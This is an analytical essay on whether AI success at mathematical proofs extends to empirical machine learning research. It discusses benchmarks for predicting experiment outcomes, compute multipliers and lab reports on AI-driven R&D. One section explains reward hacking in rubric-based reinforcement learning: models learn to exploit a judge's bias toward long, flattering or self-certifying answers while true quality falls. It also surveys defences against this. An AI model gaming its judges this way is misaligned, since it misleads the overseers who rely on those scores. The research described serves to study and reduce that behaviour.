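Twenty-five Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, accept in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) that AI can now solve major problems. But they argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. William Thurston made a similar point in 1994, writing that "what we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026).

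A famous problem is a good proxy for understanding as long as solving it requires understanding the subject better. Aaronson says that some graduate students built their whole research programmes around his conjecture and proved many special cases of it. If a company can get the answer in three days, the answer no longer guarantees that anyone has learned what those students learned.

The best reply is that people can learn from a machine's proof afterwards. Blanc and colleagues connected each step of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof to earlier work. They also extracted from it a stronger form of the Poincaré inequality, a classic result, and they consider this stronger form interesting in its own right. Similarly, OpenAI lists five papers that build on its May 2026 disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. In one of them, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues show that another well-known conjecture,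 the sum-product conjecture, is false for real numbers.

These examples show that AI proofs can lead to human understanding, but both were prominent results that experts were eager to study. Explaining a single proof took four specialists, with help from Anthropic's public models. OpenAI released results on 372 problems in one day, and Aaronson wonders when, if ever, there will be time to digest them all.

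## Fields without a proof checker: model judges and predictions of experiments

Lean can check even a long and strange proof of an open conjecture. In empirical machine learning, researchers find out whether a training method works by training a model with it, and even then the answer is often unclear.

Four conditions made the results in mathematics possible. The problem statement contains everything a solver needs. Checking a solution takes little compute and is almost never wrong. A solver can make any number of attempts without one spoiling the next. A computer can generate practice problems almost without limit. Empirical machine learning falls short of all four conditions to some degree, most seriously the first, because its problem statements don't contain everything a solver needs.

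### Facts that are not in the question

The statement of an olympiad problem and the rules of mathematics determine the answer, so a contestant needs only the right idea to find it. By contrast, the answer to a machine learning question depends on facts about the data and the network that the question doesn't contain. The full code and data determine in principle how a training run will end, but nobody knows a general way to work out the result without doing the run.

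*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that identifies dog breeds from photos, using 2,048 features from an existing network and fairly few labelled photos of each breed. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a sensible-looking change that would make the results worse. It proposed a tenfold stronger penalty on large weights in the program's first classifier. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00. One standard deviation here is the typical spread of results on that task.

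Either result would have been easy to explain. A stronger penalty makes it harder for the program to memorise its few examples, but it can also stop the program from learning real differences between breeds. Which effect is larger depends on the photos.

Some results do follow from reasoning. In another task, a program predicts whether a request for a free pizza succeeded. Claude Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that shows whether the giver's name is known. A request with a known giver has almost certainly succeeded, so thinking about what the column means is enough to predict a large gain in score. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96 standard deviations, and the actual gain was 2.75. Kimi K3 predicted a small loss. Better reasoning helps a lot when the description contains the decisive fact, as it did here, but it could not supply the missing fact about the dog photos.

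### Verdicts, repetition and practice

A training run is also a less exact test than a proof checker. Lean always gives the same result for the same proof, but two runs of the same experiment can score differently because training involves chance. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this in *TasteVal*, a test of how well models choose experiments, by repeating 24 experiments nine times each. On their scale, predicting that the next experiment will score the same as the last one gives an average error of 0.608. Even a forecaster who knew the true average score of every experiment would have an error of 0.211. At least a third of the simple forecast's error therefore comes from chance and could not be removed by better insight.

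Repeated attempts are less useful when results depend partly on chance. A wrong proof doesn't make Lean less reliable. But if researchers test 100 useless changes on the same data, and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, about five will look good. The strongest human experts in *TasteVal* guarded against this by first measuring the spread between identical runs, then ignoring any single gain smaller than that spread. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

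Practice is scarce too, though how scarce depends on the size of the experiment. AlphaProof had about 80 million formal statements to practise on. Jaffe and Sherburn spent roughly 30 hours designing each of their eight tasks. But Bansal and colleagues stopped every run after 15 minutes, only about ten times the chip time that AlphaProof used on an average statement. AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning used enough computing for more than seven million runs of that length, assuming one comparable chip per run. An AI company could plausibly give a model that much practice on tiny experiments. However, a model that had learned to predict tiny experiments might still predict large ones poorly, and a good prediction would save the most on large ones.

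### What a failed idea costs

An example with invented numbers shows how much the price of a test matters. Suppose each idea succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The average number of tests until the first success is then 1/p. If one idea in 50 works, a researcher needs 50 tests on average, and if better foresight raises the rate to one in ten, the researcher needs ten:

| Price of one test | One idea in 50 works | One idea in ten works |
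|---|---|---|
| Proof check, one cent | 50 cents | 10 cents |
| Training run, $10,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 |

The same improvement in foresight saves 40 cents in the first case and $400,000 in the second. So a developer of a theorem prover has little reason to care whether the prover guesses well or just guesses often. An AI laboratory could spend far more on thinking about each idea and still save money.

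Raising the share of good ideas from one in 50 to one in ten is demanding. A model that screens the ideas first and keeps 80% of the good ones must also throw out about 85% of the bad ones to reach one in ten. If it threw out only 80% of the bad ones, the share would rise to about one in 13 and the bill would be roughly $130,000, which is still a large saving.

Foresight also makes positive experimental results more trustworthy. If a training run makes 5% of bad ideas look good, 50 runs at the lower success rate produce on average one real success and about 2.5 false ones. Ten runs at the higher rate produce one real success and 0.45 false ones. False accepts cause the same problem in proof grading, but here the unreliable verifier is a single training run.

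Even with perfect foresight, researchers would still need one $10,000 run to confirm the idea, so foresight can cut the cost by a factor of at most 50. Where half of all ideas work, it can at most halve the cost. Foresight could help more by finding ideas with larger effects, a benefit this example ignores.

### Does practice in mathematics carry over?

If training on mathematics taught general reasoning, a laboratory could train a model where answers are easy to check and use it where they are hard to check. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight models that did well on mathematics. The tests covered other kinds of reasoning, such as science questions, coding, planning and logic, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. The gains carried over to other areas in only some models. Reinforcement learning generally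 preserved or improved other abilities, while training on worked solutions often damaged them.

So transfer does occur, but a high mathematics score doesn't guarantee it. Most of these tests also share the conditions that favour mathematics. A logic puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, and a programmer can check code by running tests. Success on such tests is little evidence of success on questions that depend on missing facts.

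Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) report a more relevant result in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They asked models which of two machine learning ideas would do better. OpenAI's o1 and o3, reasoning models that were strong at mathematics for their time, scored about the same as GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before it answers. All three scored close to 50%. The reasoning models' skill at mathematics had apparently not given them much judgement about experiments.

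### Rewards from rubrics and model judges

Another substitute for a proof checker is a language model that judges answers. Usually, someone writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The judge marks whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets. A rubric for research proposals might ask for a clear hypothesis, a baseline and a list of risks. A model could learn to write proposals that meet all three criteria but contain no good ideas.

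*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a simple equation:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

The bias term covers the judge's weaknesses, such as a preference for answers that are long, flatter the reader, or state that they are correct. Suppose one answer has a true quality of 6 and a bias of 0, while another has a true quality of 4 and a bias of 3. The judge scores them 6 and 7, so it prefers the second. Reinforcement learning then makes answers like the second more common, so the average score can rise while the true quality falls. This is called reward hacking, and it exploits the same weakness that led model graders to accept wrong proofs in olympiad solutions.

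A better judge fixes only part of this. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models against one judge and evaluated them with three strong judges from different model families. They distinguish two failures. In the first, the training judge gives credit for a criterion that the stronger judges say the answer does not meet. In the second, the answer meets the criteria, but the criteria leave out something important. Stronger judges reduced the first failure but could not prevent the second. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model as it was before training.

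A mathematical proof cannot have the second failure in the same way, because checking that every step follows is enough to establish that the proof is correct. But nobody has a complete list of what makes a research idea good.

Researchers have proposed several partial remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model can't rely on a fixed template that satisfies every criterion. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict which of a judge's known flaws a model will exploit, so that developers can screen the judge before training. Both methods may make the judge harder to exploit, but neither gives it new information about the world.

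That last limit matters most for research. A judge that reads a proposal can assess whether it is clear and consistent with earlier findings, but it can only predict whether the method works. Wen and colleagues suggest using their predictor as a reward for models that generate ideas. This could help, but it would also reward ideas that the predictor overrates, and somebody would have to keep running experiments to catch those errors.

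### Predicting which of two ideas will win

Wen and colleagues designed their test to measure foresight directly. They collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, with descriptions that left out the results. Each pair had results on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the method that did better on most of them. The test set had 1,585 human-checked pairs, each with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

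Their system has two parts. One searches for related papers from before that date and summarises them. The other is a version of GPT-4.1 that they trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the same winner when the two ideas swapped places. The results were:

| Test | System's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1,585 pairs from papers | 77% | 51.9% for GPT-4.1 without the extra training |
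| 45 pairs on language models | 64.4% | 48.9% for the majority vote of five experts |
| 33 pairs with unpublished ideas | 63.6% | 50% for a coin toss |

The result in the first row has the strongest support. Researchers usually publish methods that beat their baselines, so a model could score well just by picking the newer method. Wen and colleagues checked this and found that accuracy was about as good when the older idea won. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as preferring complicated methods. On pairs where a shortcut would have given the wrong answer, accuracy still averaged 68.5%, so the system was not relying on any one of them alone.

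The comparison with experts is weaker than it looks. It covers only 45 pairs, of which the AI system got 29 right and the experts 22, and the experts spent about nine minutes on each prediction. A panel of the best expert on each topic got 60%, but the researchers chose those experts using the same 45 pairs, which inflates the score. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that experienced researchers can easily tell which published method will perform better.

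The unpublished ideas come closest to testing real foresight, because no paper about them existed. Expert researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system got 21 of 33 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each pair also compared a new idea with its baseline, so always picking the baseline would score well if most of the new ideas failed.

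Training GPT-4.1 on outcomes alone raised its accuracy from about 51% to 77%. When the researchers trained it to write out its reasoning before each prediction, its accuracy stayed at 48%. They suspect that the reasoning was unsound, since the model was near chance to begin with. The gain came from thousands of results that other people had obtained by running experiments. This is amortised search, but a research community did the trial and error over several years.

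A later paper, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), extends the approach to much smaller models and takes its training pairs from public leaderboards. The supply of training data is still limited to experiments that somebody has already run.

Results on tests in other sciences can look more impressive than they are. In one well-known neuroscience test, models had to tell a real abstract from a copy with altered results. Wen and colleagues point out that even a small Llama model with 7 billion parameters scored above 80% after some training. Both versions contain the background and methods, written by someone who knew the real results, so the real abstract may simply fit together better. In social science, a 2026 study in *Nature* found that language models can predict the results of experiments, but Bansal and colleagues note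 that the models overestimated effect sizes.

### Predicting how much an idea will help

Picking the better of two ideas doesn't show whether it is worth the effort, so Bansal and colleagues tested whether models could predict actual scores. They took eight small tasks from past contests on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, and started each from a middling solution. Three models proposed and carried out 288 changes, half meant to improve the score and half meant to make it worse. Five models then read the existing code, the proposed change and its implementation, and predicted the new score. The researchers analysed the 269 changes with usable results.

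They measured accuracy mainly by R², which is 1 if the predictions line up perfectly with the outcomes and 0 if there is no linear relation between them. They also estimated how useful each model would be for choosing among many ideas, on the assumption that predictions and outcomes follow a bell curve:

| Model | R² | Direction correct | Gain from the model's top choice, as a share of the best idea's gain |
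|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

Always predicting a worse score would have been correct at most about 57% of the time, so even the weakest model had some predictive ability. All five models underestimated the size of the effects. When the real improvement was two standard deviations, the best model predicted about 1.2 standard deviations on average. This is a drawback for a laboratory looking for rare large gains.

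Accuracy varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on detecting abusive comments but only 0.39 on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. An average is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a model on a new problem.

More reasoning helped the leading models, unlike in the 2025 test. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest, and the other two leading models also improved, but the two weakest models didn't. This suggests that by late 2026 the strongest models reasoned about experiments well enough to benefit from doing more of it.

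The success rates of the proposals are another measure of foresight. When the models were asked to improve the score, 88% of Fable 5.1's ideas did so, compared with 62% of GPT-6 Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's. Those rates are far above the one in 50 in the invented example, but a middling contest entry is easy to improve, whereas the best methods at a leading laboratory have already been through many rounds of improvement.

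Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help researchers decide which experiments to run first but can't yet replace them. Each change was tested only once, so some of the apparent errors were noise, and the models may be somewhat more accurate than their scores indicate.

### Choosing experiments on a fixed budget

Researchers may not need to predict every result if they can choose informative experiments and learn from them quickly. *TasteVal* measures this by giving a model a research problem and a limit of 40 hours of computing on one H100, a widely used AI chip. The model being tested describes an experiment, and a second model writes the code and reports the result. The second model is the same in every run, so that coding skill isn't mistaken for skill at choosing experiments.

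The main measure is a compute multiplier. If a human expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, paid them to study the relevant field first, and used the best human attempt at each of the eight tasks as the baseline.

Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. If the multiplier of 2.3 applied to the invented example, an expert's 50 training runs would fall to about 22. This is the best direct evidence that a model can get more out of each experiment than a strong human researcher.

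Measured by the quality of the final result, regardless of the computing used, model performance doubled more slowly, about every 14.6 months, and showed no recent acceleration. When a model beats the expert's score, the three-month figure is based on how soon it reached that score, so the figure mainly describes how quickly models reach results that experts can also reach.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether thinking can replace some experiments. They made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current run had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed conditions for stopping a run. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, and total cost rose by 53%. The interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The cost was calculated for a single H100 at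 rental prices. In an experiment that used thousands of chips, the extra thinking would be a tiny part of the total cost.

Two other findings point the other way. The tasks normally give the researcher a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the score visible, so comparing them with models that couldn't see it is unfair to the models. Still, we would expect a drop of about half if much of the skill consists of reacting well to feedback.

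A language model sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most tuned a known recipe or combined published methods, and a few changed a method's structure. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did the human experts' submissions, so this doesn't suggest that the models are less inventive than people. It does mean that the multiplier measures good use of known methods.

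### What laboratories and scientists report

Benchmarks use small tasks, and the evidence from practice is mixed on whether AI research itself has sped up. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work were becoming automated. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google credited the new model's unusually high score to more computing and organisational investment.

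A few weeks later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. By this he meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. His statement differs in emphasis from the earlier one but doesn't strictly contradict it. AI could be a major contributor while progress stays on its old trend, if each further step has also become harder.

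OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025. Under standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing and data, one would expect a slowdown.

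Something beyond the usual growth in computing has probably changed at OpenAI. It could be better ideas, or it could be more experiments, since AI agents that write code let a researcher test many more ideas in a week. Better data, or more spending on small trial runs, would produce the same curve. The loss record, like an exam score, shows the result but not how many ideas failed along the way.

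Google's figures have the same weakness. The overall trend could stay flat even if AI improved the choice of experiments, because the remaining problems might have got harder, and more computing could raise the trend without any improvement in that choice. The share of code that AI writes measures how quickly experiments get built, not how good they are. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that existing data may not reflect how much of the work is automated or what effects the automation has.

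In other sciences, the bottleneck seems to have moved towards testing. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science* (September 2026). The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Backlogs may have grown because AI is not yet very good at identifying hypotheses that will fail, or because it suggests more hypotheses that deserve a test. The survey didn't measure the quality of the untested hypotheses, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

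Separating the effect of foresight from the effect of running many experiments requires counting the experiments behind each finding and holding the budget fixed. *TasteVal* does this on a small scale, but none of the figures from the laboratories or the survey do.

### How few experiments could be enough?

Better reasoning is useful if it lets a model put the good experiments near the front of the queue, even if the model can't deduce how training will turn out. A top choice that achieves 70% of the best idea's gain is worth a lot when a run costs $10,000, and far more when it costs millions. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes methods that forecast the end of a run from its first part and stop it early if the forecast is poor. These savings multiply, so a model that halves both the number of runs and their average length cuts the bill by three quarters.

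An AI that does research may also start with more facts than any person has. It can read the published literature and, inside a laboratory, the records of every past run. The answers to many questions that seem to need an experiment may already be in the literature or those records. A model that can find and combine the relevant results could seem to have deduced the answer, and in practice this would be just as useful as if it had.

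The sceptic can accept nearly all of this and still ask where the records of past experiments came from. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) instructs its forecasting model to distinguish predictions based on similar past experiments from those based on how a method works. The quality of the first kind is limited by the experiments already done. The second kind is closer to what an olympiad contestant does, but in the dog-breed example two strong models gave sensible arguments and were both wrong. Wen and colleagues' predictor became useful only after it had been given thousands of outcomes, and scaling laws, the most successful forecasting tool in machine learning, also require a series of completed runs.

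Results are hardest to predict for new methods, because they have few close precedents. They are also hard to predict for a laboratory working at a larger scale than anyone before it, because its past results come from smaller models. Reasoning can suggest which experiment would distinguish between the possibilities, and a good choice may settle the question in one run instead of 20. Somebody still has to do that run, and the first few such runs would be the only source of data on how well a model predicts the rest.

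The sceptic's argument therefore sets a minimum number of experiments, but that minimum may be far below the number laboratories run now. If 98% of a laboratory's runs fail, as in the invented example, it could cut them to a fiftieth before it started to lose facts it needs. Laboratories don't publish their failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how large a cut is possible in practice.
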